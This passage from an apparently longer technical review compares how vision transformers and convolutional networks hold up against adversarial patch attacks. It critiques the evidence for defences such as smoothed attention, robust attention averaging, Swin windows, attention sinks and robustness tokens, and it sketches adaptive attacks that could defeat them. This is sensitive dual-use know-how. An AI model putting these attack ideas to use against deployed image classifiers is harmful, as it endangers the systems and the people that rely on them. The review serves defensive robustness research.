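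Patch position is a likely reason. Gu and colleagues averaged over all positions, while Fu and colleagues attacked each ResNet where its gradient was largest. Position matters much more for ResNets than for DeiTs, so averaging makes the ResNets look stronger. When the attack could change pixels by any amount, choosing the position by gradient instead of at random raised ResNet-50's fooling rate from 58.5% to 68.5%. The effect could be larger when changes are limited to 8/255, because a faint change in a poor position may not fool the model.

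Training may also contribute, since Fu and colleagues used the official ResNet weights instead of retraining with the DeiT recipe. But training cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the papers also report different results for DeiT-S, which had the same recipe in both. Without a pixel limit and with the patch in a typical position, the fooling rate for DeiT-S was 61.5% in one study and 90.7% in the other. Gu and colleagues tested only images that both models in a pair classified correctly, which excludes many borderline cases and tends to lower every rate. They also kept pixel values within the valid range, but this makes little difference when the changes are at most 8/255.

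Gu and colleagues generally used 10,000 steps and Fu and colleagues used 250, so a longer attack does not explain the lower rates. The shorter attack's steps may have been too large for the budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, since its step size usually starts at 0.2 and falls to about 0.06. If Fu and colleagues kept those settings, a single step could move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and the attack may have missed successful changes for both architectures.

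The two studies also disagree when the attack covers a larger area. For a square covering four tokens, Gu and colleagues found fooling rates of 38.7% for DeiT-small and 20.9% for ResNet-50. With four separate patches, Fu and colleagues' figures convert to 64.4% and 80.3%. Attacking the retrained ResNets in their weakest position would show how much of the conflict comes from position and how much from training. Until someone runs that test, Fu and colleagues' result is the better guide to attacks on a standard ResNet when the attacker can choose the position, and Gu and colleagues' result is the better comparison of architectures after equal training.

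### Newer models and a larger sample

In their follow-up to the 2021 token attack, Joshi and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 10,000 images. The paper is undated, but it includes ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network from 2023. It also adds BEiT, a transformer that uses ordinary image patches and was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, and DeiT3, a later version of DeiT. These are some of the robust accuracies, in per cent, when the attacker could change the chosen tokens by any amount.

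| Model | Type | No attack | 1 token | 2 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | transformer | 85.03 | 59.46 | 39.95 | 10.46 |
| DeiT3-Small | transformer | 81.46 | 21.34 | 4.88 | 0.25 |
| DeiT3-Large | transformer | 84.62 | 55.27 | 16.07 | 0.33 |
| BEiT-Base | transformer | 84.69 | 54.46 | 35.09 | 10.30 |
| BEiT-Large | transformer | 87.34 | 67.58 | 52.61 | 24.76 |
| Swin-Base | transformer with local windows | 85.11 | 73.11 | 62.33 | 34.48 |
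| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 80.10 | 38.33 | 20.78 | 4.65 |
| ResNet-101-D | convolutional | 82.10 | 54.53 | 39.62 | 19.28 |
| ConvNeXt V2-Large | convolutional | 86.89 | 65.45 | 48.29 | 24.15 |

With one token changed, the plain ViT did better than both ResNets, although it had done worse than both in 2021. Its five-point lead over ResNet-101-D is too large to be due to chance. With two tokens changed, ViT and ResNet-101-D were level, and with five, ResNet-101-D led by nine points.

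The DeiT results also depend on how many tokens the attack changes. Four of the six versions did better than ResNet-50 when one token changed, but all six did worse when two changed. When five changed, all six fell below 1% accuracy. In both earlier comparisons, too, the architectures differed more consistently with two tokens changed than with one.

The three Swin models were the most robust to one or two changed tokens, with the possible exception of the largest ConvNeXt V2, which has conflicting scores for one changed token: 73.28% in a separate table and 61.76% in the detailed results. Joshi and colleagues attribute Swin's robustness to the way its attention windows shift between layers, and suggest that learning to fill in hidden patches made BEiT less dependent on any single patch. But with one changed token, the base versions of BEiT and BEiT v2 did slightly worse than the plain ViT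 and only the large versions did better, so model size could explain part of BEiT's advantage.

The transformer again did better than the convolutional networks when the altered squares were smaller. When the attack changed five squares of 8 by 8 pixels, ViT kept 51.07% accuracy, ResNet-101-D 44.65% and ResNet-50 22.89%. ViT fell behind ResNet-101-D only when the squares were 16 by 16 pixels.

### Whether the attack was strong enough

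The follow-up's results show that its attack failed to find some changes that would have fooled the model. ConvViT-Tiny, a small hybrid of convolution and attention, kept 18.35% accuracy when the attack changed 256 scattered pixels, but only 4.03% when it changed one whole token, which is also 256 pixels. A perfect scattered attack could have chosen those same pixels, so it would have left accuracy no higher than 4.03%.

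Lovisotto and colleagues' results suggest that the one-token attack also failed to find many perturbations that would have caused errors. Their ViT-B and ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy before the attack as the two models in the follow-up. Under PGD with momentum, the ViT's accuracy was 56 points lower than under attack in the follow-up, even with the patch fixed in a corner. ResNet-50's accuracy was only about seven points lower with the patch in the centre, so the transformer was again the weaker model.

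One possible cause is that the token attack's steps shrink with the gradient, so the attack can stall on a very confident model. A weak attack therefore explains the ViT's lead over the ResNets much better than greater robustness does.

The same caution applies to the high scores for Swin, BEiT and ConvNeXt V2. Gu and colleagues' longer attack and Du and colleagues' tests with Patch-Fool give some support for Swin's score. The studies here give no such support for BEiT or ConvNeXt V2, so both could be considerably less robust than the table suggests.

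### CLIP

The most fragile models in the follow-up were versions of CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with the names of the classes. Its image encoder can be a ViT or a ResNet, so CLIP allows another comparison between the architectures. The table shows Joshi and colleagues' results.

| Model | No attack | 1 token | 2 tokens |
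|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 66.83% | 1.48% | 0.14% |
| CLIP with ViT-L/14 | 73.54% | 3.61% | 1.27% |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 58.36% | 6.55% | 1.97% |
| CLIP with ResNet-101 | 61.18% | 7.24% | 2.53% |
| CLIP after fine-tuning on ImageNet | 80.16% | 37.10% | 20.26% |

A single token overturned at least 95% of the correct answers from CLIP's two transformer versions and about 88% of those from its ResNet versions. That gap is much smaller than the one between CLIP's ResNet-50 and the ordinary ResNet-50, which kept 38.33%. How a model learned and how it chooses its answer can therefore matter more than whether it uses a ViT or a ResNet. A stronger attack could only lower these scores further, so a weak attack is not a concern here.

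Joshi and colleagues report that fine-tuned CLIP models are still less robust than convolutional networks. The fine-tuned model in the table is less robust than ConvNeXt V2 and ResNet-101-D, but about level with ResNet-50 and slightly better than Wide ResNet, which kept 34.59%.

### Attackers who can only query the model

Black-box attacks produce a much smaller difference between transformers and convolutional networks. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that draws thin coloured rectangles on an image. It adds the rectangles that most reduce the model's confidence in its answer, then repeatedly tries to replace each with a better one. The attacker needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients.

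The table compares STROKE with three other black-box attacks on 500 ImageNet images. Patch-RS searches at random for one harmful patch, IMPACT evolves irregular patches with several parts, and TPA uses patches made from image textures. Success rates are in per cent within 10,000 queries, with ResNet-50 first and ViT-B/16 second.

| Attack | About 1% of the image | About 2% of the image |
|---|---|---|
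| STROKE | 92.8 / 95.8 | 98.4 / 95.2 |
| IMPACT | 90.0 / 88.4 | 96.4 / 95.0 |
| Patch-RS | 88.2 / 86.2 | 93.6 / 91.8 |
| TPA | 51.0 / 48.4 | 57.0 / 55.2 |

ResNet-50 was slightly easier to fool in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer and could change 1% of the image, STROKE succeeded 69.6% of the time against the ViT and 31.8% against the ResNet. IMPACT succeeded more often against the ResNet, at 38.4% compared with 30.6% for the ViT. STROKE's area limits are only approximate because they apply to the average over a batch of images, so it may cover more of some images than others.

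ResNet-50 had a clear advantage against Lovisotto and colleagues' black-box attack, but their patch was smaller and stayed in a corner, where ResNets are hardest to fool. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, the attacker can choose which positions to change and can change a larger area, which probably explains why the ResNet's advantage disappeared.

A transformer may be harder to fool than a convolutional network when the attacker sees only the final label. In *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) paste a rectangle from another photograph over the original, then use an evolutionary search to find a smaller rectangle that still changes the label. The attack always succeeds eventually, so they measure the area it needs. On average, the rectangle covered 10.00% of the image for ResNet-152, 13.84% for ViT-B and 14.76% for MLP-Mixer.

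These rectangles cover the equivalent of about 20 image patches for the ResNet and 27 for the ViT. Their pixels come from ordinary photographs, and the attack adjusts only their size and position. The test is therefore closer to covering part of an object than to designing a patch that attracts attention. Gu and colleagues likewise found that transformers cope better than convolutional networks with natural damage to many patches.

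### Patches made on other models

Small adversarial patches rarely work on a model that the attacker did not use to make them. When Gu and colleagues moved 16-by-16-pixel patches between their four models, the fooling rate never exceeded 2.2%. Much larger patches transferred more often in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but unevenly. White-box patches made on ResNet-152 fooled ViT-B 5.3% of the time, while those made on ViT-B fooled ResNet-152 19.6% of the time. The patches made on ViT-B were larger on average, which may explain part of the difference.

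*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) reports the largest apparent advantage for transformers. Adversarial patches succeeded 46.11% of the time against ResNet-18 and 0.71% against ViT-B/16. The patches came from *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), a set of ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each covering about 5% of the image. They had been optimised to fool AlexNet, SqueezeNet and ResNet-18, which are all convolutional networks, so ResNet-18 was tested on patches designed partly against it, and no transformer was used in making them.

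The next table separates the networks Pintor and colleagues used from those they did not. All figures are percentages, and success means the model gave the wrong class the patch was designed to produce.

| Model | Used to make the patches | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yes | 64.62 | 8.38 | 26.26 |
| SqueezeNet | yes | 66.62 | 10.45 | 58.00 |
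| ResNet-18 | yes | 76.08 | 29.78 | 46.11 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 82.70 | 60.85 | 7.04 |
| VGG-16 | no | 78.30 | 46.45 | 11.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | no | 85.10 | 82.68 | 0.71 |
| Swin-Tiny | no | 85.74 | 83.71 | 0.67 |

The fairer comparison is between ResNet-50 and the ViT, because neither was used to make the patches. The patches had a success rate of 7.04% on ResNet-50 and 0.71% on the ViT, and they lowered accuracy by 22 points and about two points, respectively. Transformers did resist these patches better, but patches made on convolutional networks may transfer more easily to other convolutional networks, so the result is little evidence of how transformers would handle patches designed for them. Supporting Kumar and Agarwal's conclusion that the results expose architectural biases in convolutional models would require a matching test with patches made on ViTs.

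How vulnerable a model appears also depends on whether one measures accuracy or targeted success. Pintor and colleagues found that their patches almost never made adversarially trained ResNet-50s predict the intended class, but still lowered their accuracy about as much as that of ordinarily trained models. Patches with a low targeted success rate can therefore still cause many other errors. The patches did little harm to the ViT by either measure.

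Kumar and Agarwal also added natural noise to the patched images. With impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, accuracy fell to 12.49% for ResNet-50 and 62.84% for ViT-B/16. The patches' success rates, which measure how often the model predicts the intended wrong class, rose to 30.34% for ResNet-50 and 5.70% for ViT-B/16. The accuracy figures combine the effects of patch and noise. But noise alone would rarely produce the intended class, so the higher success rates evidently mean that noise made the patches more effective.

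### Patches designed for printing

A printed patch has to work at different sizes and angles and in different light, so an attacker cannot align it exactly with a ViT's grid. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) imitated these conditions by rotating, resizing and distorting patches as they optimised them, and by adding creases like those in clothing. They attacked four ViT-B/16 models that decide whether an image contains a person.

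The patches made the models miss the person between 40.04% and 99.97% of the time. The most resistant model was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of labelled images, and the most vulnerable was DINO, which was trained without labels. Cools and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied training data improve resistance. But each patch was optimised for a different number of steps, and four models are too few to separate the effect of the amount of training data from that of the training method.

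The patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, so some may have worked by hiding the person. The results do not include a plain patch of the same size, which would have shown how often this happened. Cools and colleagues tested the patches digitally instead of printing them. They also did not attack a convolutional classifier, so their results show that ViTs can fail under large, distorted patches, but not whether they fail more often than convolutional networks.

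### The conditions compared

The table covers ordinarily trained models unless it says otherwise. "Plain transformers" means ViT and DeiT, whose attention covers the whole image.

| Condition | Weaker family | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few words replaced by near-synonyms | Word-level convolutional networks, compared with BERT | Jin and colleagues; pretraining probably explains much of the gap |
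| Every pixel changed by up to about one brightness level | Usually convolutional networks | Bai and colleagues found only a small gap between closely matched models |
| Every pixel changed by up to 4/255, after adversarial training | Neither | Bai and colleagues matched the two by changing the ResNet's activation function |
| Up to about 50 pixels changed freely in one patch | Convolutional networks | Fu and colleagues, in both pairs of models |
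| One whole patch changed by up to 8/255 | Disputed | Fu and colleagues found ResNets weaker; Gu and colleagues found DeiTs weaker |
| One whole patch changed without limit | Usually plain transformers | DeiT-B and ResNet-152 are level under the ordinary loss |
| Two or more whole patches changed without limit | Plain transformers | Clearer than with one patch, though the follow-up by Joshi and colleagues has exceptions |
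| About 250 scattered pixels changed freely | Probably convolutional networks | Fu and colleagues; the weaker 2021 attack gave mixed results |
| One small patch, with Swin as the transformer | No clear difference | Gu and colleagues; Swin did better than most convolutional networks in a weaker attack |
| Black-box attack on 1–2% of the image, with access to probabilities | No consistent difference | Gupta and colleagues |
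| Rectangle pasted from another photograph, with access only to labels | Convolutional networks | Chen and colleagues; the ResNet fails with a smaller rectangle |
| Large patch made on convolutional networks and moved to another model | Convolutional networks | Kumar and Agarwal; no matching test with patches made on transformers |
| Natural damage to many image patches | Convolutional networks | Gu and colleagues, after equal training |
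| Printed patch | Unknown | Cools and colleagues tested only transformers, and only digitally |

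## Transformer designs that limit the influence of one token

An attention head combines tokens in the weighted average $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The influence of an altered token therefore depends on its attention weight $A_{ij}$, on how far its value $v_j$ lies from the other values, and on how many tokens can attend to it. Researchers have tried to limit each of these factors, some to stop adversarial patches and others for different reasons, such as saving computation or coping with noisy photographs.

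### Smoothing the attention weights

After finding that adversarial patches attract attention, Gu and colleagues proposed *smoothed attention*, which divides every score $Z_{ij}$ by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{l} \exp(Z_{il}/T)}$$

Dividing the scores by $T$ narrows the gaps between them and makes the weights more even. In the earlier example of attention capture, a key with a score of 6 among 196 keys with a score of 0 received 67% of the weight. With $T = 1.3$, the score becomes 4.6 and the weight falls to 34%.

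Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1.3 on DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, which had fooling rates of 61.5% and 63.3% without smoothing. They report that smoothing made both models more robust and reduced accuracy only slightly, but they plot the smoothed fooling rates as curves without giving figures. Smoothing also helped LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, but made almost no difference to Swin.

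They do not say whether they made new patches for the smoothed models. Their patches were fragile, and moving one by a single pixel cut its fooling rate on DeiT-small to 0.27%. If they reused patches made on the original models, almost any change to the network might have disrupted them, and the improvement would be weak evidence about attention.

Even if the patches were new, an attacker can respond by raising the score further. At $T = 1.3$, a score of 7.8 brings the weight back to 67%, and a score of 10 gives 92%. The softmax sets no upper limit on scores, and trained models can produce very large ones. Lovisotto and colleagues measured a stretch factor of 61 for the query and key matrices in ViT-B's first layer, and smoothing with $T = 1.3$ has the same effect as reducing that factor to 47. Their Attention-Fool attack would be a natural test of smoothing because it raises scores directly,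 but they did not try it on a smoothed model. Smoothing could still stop some attacks, because the attacker has to produce the higher score with valid pixel values.

Smoothing may also make the attacker's search easier. When one token dominates an attention head with a score of 10, a temperature of 1.3 makes the other tokens' weights about seven times as responsive to changes in their scores, which gives a gradient attack larger gradients to follow.

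A hard upper limit on each attention weight would be stricter, but it would not limit a patch's total influence, because tokens that take in some of the patch's content in one layer pass it on in the next. An attacker with several patches could also reach the limit with each of them.

### Replacing the average

A single input can move a weighted average far from most of the other inputs. If an attacker changes the value of token $p$ by $\Delta$ and the weights stay the same, the output changes by $a_p \Delta$, where $a_p$ is the token's weight. A large enough $\Delta$ can therefore move the output any distance, however small $a_p$ is.

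Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, explain this by treating attention as a least-squares problem. The average $z = \sum_j a_j v_j$ is the point that minimises

$$\sum_j a_j \lVert v_j - z \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j a_j (v_j - z) = 0$, so $z$ is the weighted average, because the weights sum to 1. Each token's pull on $z$ is proportional to $a_j \lVert v_j - z \rVert$, so doubling its distance from $z$ doubles its pull. If the penalty is the distance instead of its square, each token's pull depends only on its weight, as in a median. Hou and colleagues get their best results on images with a third penalty, under which the pull weakens with distance and reaches zero at a cut-off $\gamma$.

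There is no simple formula for the minimum under this penalty, so their method starts from the ordinary average and improves it in steps. At each step it computes

$$w_j = \max\left(\frac{1}{\lVert v_j - z \rVert} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\, 0\right), \qquad z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}$$

Suppose five tokens have equal attention weights and one-dimensional values of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 10, where the attacker controls the last. All five values average 2.8, but the first four average 1. With $\gamma = 4$, the last token is 7.2 away from the overall average and gets a weight of zero. The estimate moves to 1.52 after one step, 1.25 after two and 1.06 after three.

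The method makes the attack slightly more effective if the attacker has also drawn most of the attention to the altered token. If that token has 90% of the attention and the other four share the rest equally, the average is 9.1. All four unaltered tokens are more than 4 away from this average, so the first step discards them and moves the estimate to 10. This happens because the method uses the attention weights as the softmax produced them, and a robust estimate generally protects only against corruption of a minority of the weight. This type of defence therefore works better against attacks that act through a token's content than against attacks like Attention-Fool. Real transformers also normalise each token's vector before attention, which already prevents values from growing without limit and makes the attention weight the more useful target for an attacker.

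Hou and colleagues designed the layer to fit into a trained transformer without further training, and tested it mostly on text. Their image tests used PGD and the one-step gradient attack, which change every pixel slightly, so they do not show how well the layer resists an adversarial patch. On ImageNet, the layer raised a ViT's accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 0.1% to 23.1%, but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 90.7% to 88.6%.

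The paper's main results on the small images of CIFAR-10 are more impressive, but they combine the best figures from several settings. The table below compares them with the results from individual settings, in per cent.

| Model | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 98.74 | 34.61 | 1.83 | 0.26 |
| Combined row in the main table | 98.40 | 77.39 | 48.11 | 33.40 |
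| 3 steps, $\gamma = 2$ | 98.40 | 56.41 | 6.19 | 2.95 |
| 3 steps, $\gamma = 4$ | 95.79 | 65.15 | 12.65 | 6.47 |
| 8 steps, $\gamma = 4$ | 91.36 | 76.16 | 47.22 | 33.40 |

The model that is still 98.40% accurate without an attack is only 2.95% accurate under an attack at 8/255. Using eight steps raises accuracy under this attack to 33.40%, but lowers accuracy without an attack by more than seven points. By Hou and colleagues' count, eight steps also require about 8.5 times as many operations to calculate attention.

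PGD may also have missed many successful attacks. With six steps and $\gamma = 4$, the model kept 77.39% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 but 76.01% under the one-step attack. Repeated steps should do at least as much damage as a single one, and they did far more on the ordinary ViT, which kept 34.61% under PGD and 60.43% under the one-step attack. The cut-off could be responsible, because once a token's weight reaches zero, a small change to its value doesn't affect the output, and the attacker gets no useful gradient from it. An adaptive attack could replace the cut-off with a smooth function when computing gradients, or keep the altered token just within the cut-off. Hou and colleagues report neither test for images.

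In *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (2021), Mu and Wagner had earlier proposed a similar method specifically for adversarial patches, also replacing the average with an estimate that outliers affect less. The same objection applies in principle to any such estimate that relies on the attention weights, because a patch that holds most of the weight no longer counts as an outlier.

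### Windows in Swin

Swin limits which tokens can attend to an altered one. It cuts a 224 by 224 image into a grid of 56 by 56 tokens, each covering 4 by 4 pixels, and divides the grid into windows of 7 by 7 tokens. Each token attends only to the 49 tokens in its own window. Every second layer shifts the window boundaries, usually by three tokens, so that neighbouring regions are not isolated. Between stages, Swin merges each group of 2 by 2 tokens into one, so each token covers 8, then 16, then 32 pixels on each side. In the last stage, a single window covers the whole image.

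In Swin's first stage, an altered square of 16 by 16 pixels changes at least 16 tokens, but most of the image's other tokens cannot attend to them. By the third stage, the square may correspond to a single token in one of four windows. Gu and colleagues suggest that Swin resists adversarial patches because the shifting windows group a patch with different tokens, which makes it hard to design one patch that works against every group.

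Swin's windows limit an altered token's reach but can increase its weight within that reach. If one key has a score of 6 and the others have scores of 0, its attention weight is 89% in a window of 49 tokens, compared with 67% among 197 tokens. This fits the earlier finding that Swin did well against a patch of 16 by 16 pixels but poorly against one of 48 by 48 pixels, which is larger than a first-stage window.

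In their follow-up study, Joshi and colleagues trained four Swin models with different shifts and ran their token attack on each. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for altered squares of four sizes.

| Size of altered squares (pixels) | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.04 | 82.01 | 82.02 | 81.94 |
| 1 by 1 | 78.56 | 79.75 | 80.18 | 79.89 |
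| 4 by 4 | 71.62 | 73.82 | 75.20 | 74.37 |
| 8 by 8 | 60.31 | 64.00 | 66.80 | 64.55 |
| 16 by 16 | 33.52 | 36.18 | 42.49 | 38.07 |

All three shifts did better than no shift at every size. A shift of 3 did worse than a shift of 2 at every size, although Joshi and colleagues conclude that robustness increases with the shift. They also report that the largest improvement came from increasing the shift from 0 to 1. This is true for the three smaller sizes, but for squares of 16 by 16 pixels, that increase gained 2.7 points, while going from 1 to 2 gained 6.3.

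Swin's tokens do not overlap, although they describe the shift as the number of pixels by which neighbouring tokens overlap and argue that this overlap makes the model less dependent on any single token. The shift moves the window boundaries and is measured in tokens rather than pixels, so a shift of 2 is 8 pixels in the first stage and 16 in the second. If tokens of 4 by 4 pixels overlapped by three pixels, a new one would start at every pixel, and the model would have almost 49,000 tokens instead of 3,136.

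Joshi and colleagues also credit "patch merging", but in Swin that term refers to the step that joins each 2 by 2 block of tokens between stages. They describe changing only the shift, so their experiment does not test merging.

In this experiment, Swin became more robust when its windows exchanged more information. This fits poorly with the idea that confinement protects the model, because shifting the windows also lets an altered token influence more of the image. Shifting may help because tokens near the altered square receive information from unaffected windows. The experiment covers only one trained model per shift, and two models trained in the same way can differ by chance. Shifting improved robustness at all four sizes, but the ranking of shifts 1, 2 and 3 is less certain.

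The attack used the ordinary loss and was not tailored to Swin. An adaptive attack could target the scores inside each window, or place the patch across a window boundary to reach several windows.

### Convolutional input layers

In a plain ViT, an attacker who rewrites one square aligned with the patch grid controls all the pixels that form its token. Some designs begin with a few convolutional layers, whose filters overlap. With four layers of 3 by 3 filters that each halve the resolution, every token depends on a region of 31 by 31 pixels. A rewritten square of 16 by 16 pixels makes up at most about 27% of the region any token depends on, but it can affect up to nine tokens instead of one.

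It is unclear whether starting a transformer with convolutional layers makes it harder to fool. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the fooling rate for LeViT, which starts this way, was between those of the plain ViTs and the convolutional networks. But LeViT also differs from a ViT in its later layers, so the initial convolutions may not explain the result. Their test of patches placed off the grid is a rough guide, because it also prevented the attacker from fully controlling a token. This lowered DeiT-small's fooling rate by about 14 points, but the model was still easy to fool.

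In the follow-up by Joshi and colleagues, three "ConvViT" models kept 26.44%, 10.62% and 4.03% accuracy when the attack changed one token, while the plain ViT kept 59.46%. These low scores may not be evidence against hybrids with convolutional input layers. The follow-up cites a paper on adding convolutions to transformers, but the names of the three model sizes suggest that it tested the similarly named ConViT. ConViT cuts the image into ordinary patches and uses attention that starts training by imitating a convolution.

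Such layers can be a disadvantage against pixel-level attacks. Shao and colleagues found that putting a ResNet in front of a ViT removed most of the ViT's resistance to high-frequency changes. A 2022 study by Croce and Hein, cited by Joshi and colleagues, found that starting a network with separate patches improved its robustness to changes with a limited $\ell_2$ norm but made little difference under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. A designer may therefore have to choose between protecting a model from attacks that rewrite one patch and protecting it from faint changes across the whole image.

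### Training against dependence on a few tokens

In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021), Mao, Qi and colleagues tested the parts of a ViT separately and built the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT) from those that improved robustness. RVT has convolutional layers at the input and learns a multiplier for the attention score of each pair of positions. The multipliers can reduce the attention between certain positions, but they are the same for every image, so an attacker who knows them can still try to raise the score.

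RVT (Robust Vision Transformer) has not been shown to be as robust to token attacks as its name suggests, and it still loses accuracy on naturally damaged images. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, report that the accuracy of RVT and FAN, another design built for robustness, drops by more than 15% on images with corruptions such as Gaussian noise. They suspect that self-attention is the cause, because it works on patches and can become too sensitive to changes in them. Gu and colleagues found that DeiT coped with natural damage better than a ResNet trained the same way. The two findings are compatible, since a transformer can lose a lot of accuracy and still lose less than a convolutional network.

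In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023), Guo, Stutz and Schiele observed that attention often depends on a few tokens and that noise or blur can change which tokens those are. They tried to correct this through training. Their method averages each token with its neighbours, using learned weights, so that attention to a token also draws on the area around it. It also adds a term to the training loss that penalises different tokens for having similar attention weights.

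The added term discourages the pattern that an attention attack is meant to create, in which every token attends to the same patch. If two tokens both give 90% of their weight to the same patch and spread the rest evenly, the cosine similarity of their weights is almost 1. If they favor different patches, it is close to 0. But two tokens that spread their attention evenly over the whole image also have a similarity of 1, even though no patch dominates. The penalty therefore encourages tokens to attend to different places from each other, but not to spread their own attention more evenly.

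Guo, Stutz and Schiele designed the method for natural corruptions such as noise and blur. Training shapes how a model behaves on the images it has seen, but an attacker could still find an unusual patch that draws attention from all the tokens. The training would probably have to include such patches to defend against them, as adversarial training does.

### Attention sinks

Large attention weights are also common without an attack. An *attention sink* is a token that receives far more attention than its content justifies. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of the effect. In BERT, the sinks are markers that begin or separate texts, and in vision transformers they are often uninformative background patches. In widely used language models such as LLaMA, the first token can receive the most attention in 98% of heads.

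A common explanation is that the softmax forces each token's attention weights to sum to 1. When nothing is relevant to a token, the head must still assign that weight, and assigning it to a token with little content is harmless.

The usual test for a sink compares the total attention a token receives with the average over all tokens. Su and colleagues mention a threshold of 1,000 times the average, which no token in a standard ViT could reach. Each of the 197 tokens gives out a total attention of 1, so the average received is 1 and the most any token can receive is 197. Finding sinks in images of ordinary size therefore requires a lower threshold.

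Sinks complicate several of the designs above. Suppose a head gives a sink a score of 10 and the other 196 tokens a score of 0. The sink receives 99.1% of the weight, and the others share 0.9%. Smoothing with $T = 1.3$ raises their share to 8.2%, so a head that had been nearly inactive outputs about nine times as much of their content. This is one reason a higher temperature could reduce accuracy. Gu and colleagues' argument that smoothing keeps an attacked token closer to its original vector also has a gap, because in a head like this, smoothing changes the vector even without an attack.

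A sink can also protect the model, because it takes attention weight that an altered patch would otherwise receive. A patch with a score of 8 would receive 94% of the weight if all the others had a score of 0, but only 12% if one of them were a sink with a score of 10. The protection ends once the patch's score passes the sink's, and at 12 the patch would receive 88%.

If the sink is a background patch, an attacker could rewrite it and exploit the attention it receives. Patch-Fool attacks the patch that receives the most attention, so it may often target a sink without being designed to. Choosing that patch instead of a random one lowered DeiT's accuracy by less than three additional points, which suggests that starting from a sink gives an attacker little advantage. A sink outside the image would be safer, since the attacker could not rewrite it. The remedies Su and colleagues list include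 learned biases in the attention calculation and modified versions of the softmax, which can remove the need for an image patch to receive unused attention.

### Secret extra tokens

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, add ten learned tokens to the image patches and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They train these tokens so that the model produces nearly the same representation of an image as before, whether or not someone has attacked it. If $f$ is the original model, $x$ a clean image, $x'$ an attacked version and $r$ the extra tokens, the training maximises

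$$\cos\big(f([r, x]),\, f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r, x']),\, f(x)\big)$$

The first term keeps the model useful on ordinary images, and the second undoes the attack. Training takes about 200 steps on 1,600 images, which is far less computation than ordinary adversarial training.

Pulfer and colleagues tested the method mainly on DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, with a small classifier on top. Each cell gives the per cent accuracy on ImageNet without and then with the extra tokens.

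| Model | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small | 80.0 / 78.5 | 0.0 / 31.9 | 0.5 / 29.5 |
| DINOv2 base | 83.4 / 83.1 | 0.0 / 50.0 | 0.9 / 46.4 |
| DINOv2 large | 85.5 / 84.2 | 0.3 / 62.9 | 1.8 / 60.1 |
| DINOv2 giant | 85.2 / 85.6 | 0.3 / 63.1 | not tested |

These results depend on keeping the extra tokens secret. Pulfer and colleagues made all the attacked images on the original model, which lacks those tokens, and then tested them on the defended one. They call the attacks white-box because the attacker knows the architecture, parameters and training data. By NIST's definition, the attacks are closer to transfer attacks, because the attacker does not know the extra tokens.

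Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens and use them to build a stronger attack, but they argue that the attacker would have to guess how many tokens the defender uses and in which layers. However, training a set takes so little time that an attacker could train many sets and look for changes that defeat them all. An attacker who can query the defended model could also use a black-box attack, which does not need the tokens. The paper includes neither test, so the accuracies in the table are best read as protection against an attacker with only the public model.

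The attacks also changed whole images. The method does not limit how much attention an altered patch can receive, although the extra tokens compete with it. Showing that the extra tokens help against adversarial patches would require a separate test, with such patches among the training attacks.

*Massive activations* are extremely large numbers in the vectors of a few tokens. Earlier studies linked them to attention sinks and found that they act as a nearly constant bias in the attention calculation. Pulfer and colleagues compared the largest activation in each layer for a clean image and its attacked version. The attack greatly reduced the massive activations in the large versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, but slightly increased them in DeiT-III. The extra tokens restored them to about their normal size in DINOv2 but seemed to make them even larger in OpenCLIP.

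This suggests that an attack can succeed partly by disturbing a model's sinks, without making any altered patch attract attention. The evidence is weak because the comparison uses only one image per model. The robustness tokens also improved smaller models that have no massive activations, so restoring these activations cannot be the only way they work. Adding extra tokens is not enough by itself. Pulfer and colleagues also tested versions of DINOv2 trained with "registers", learned tokens meant to absorb unused attention. Without the robustness tokens, those versions kept less than 1% accuracy under PGD.

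## Finding or outvoting altered image patches

A defence can deal with the altered patch itself without changing attention. Some defences look for suspicious tokens and neutralise them before they can affect the answer. Others classify many partly hidden copies of the image and combine the answers. A small patch can then corrupt only some of the copies, and sometimes one can prove that the rest will outvote them.

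### Hiding tokens that attract attention

Adversarial patches often receive high attention from the transformer, so a simple defence is to hide the image patch that receives the most. *ViTGuard* (2024) uses attention to detect adversarial images.

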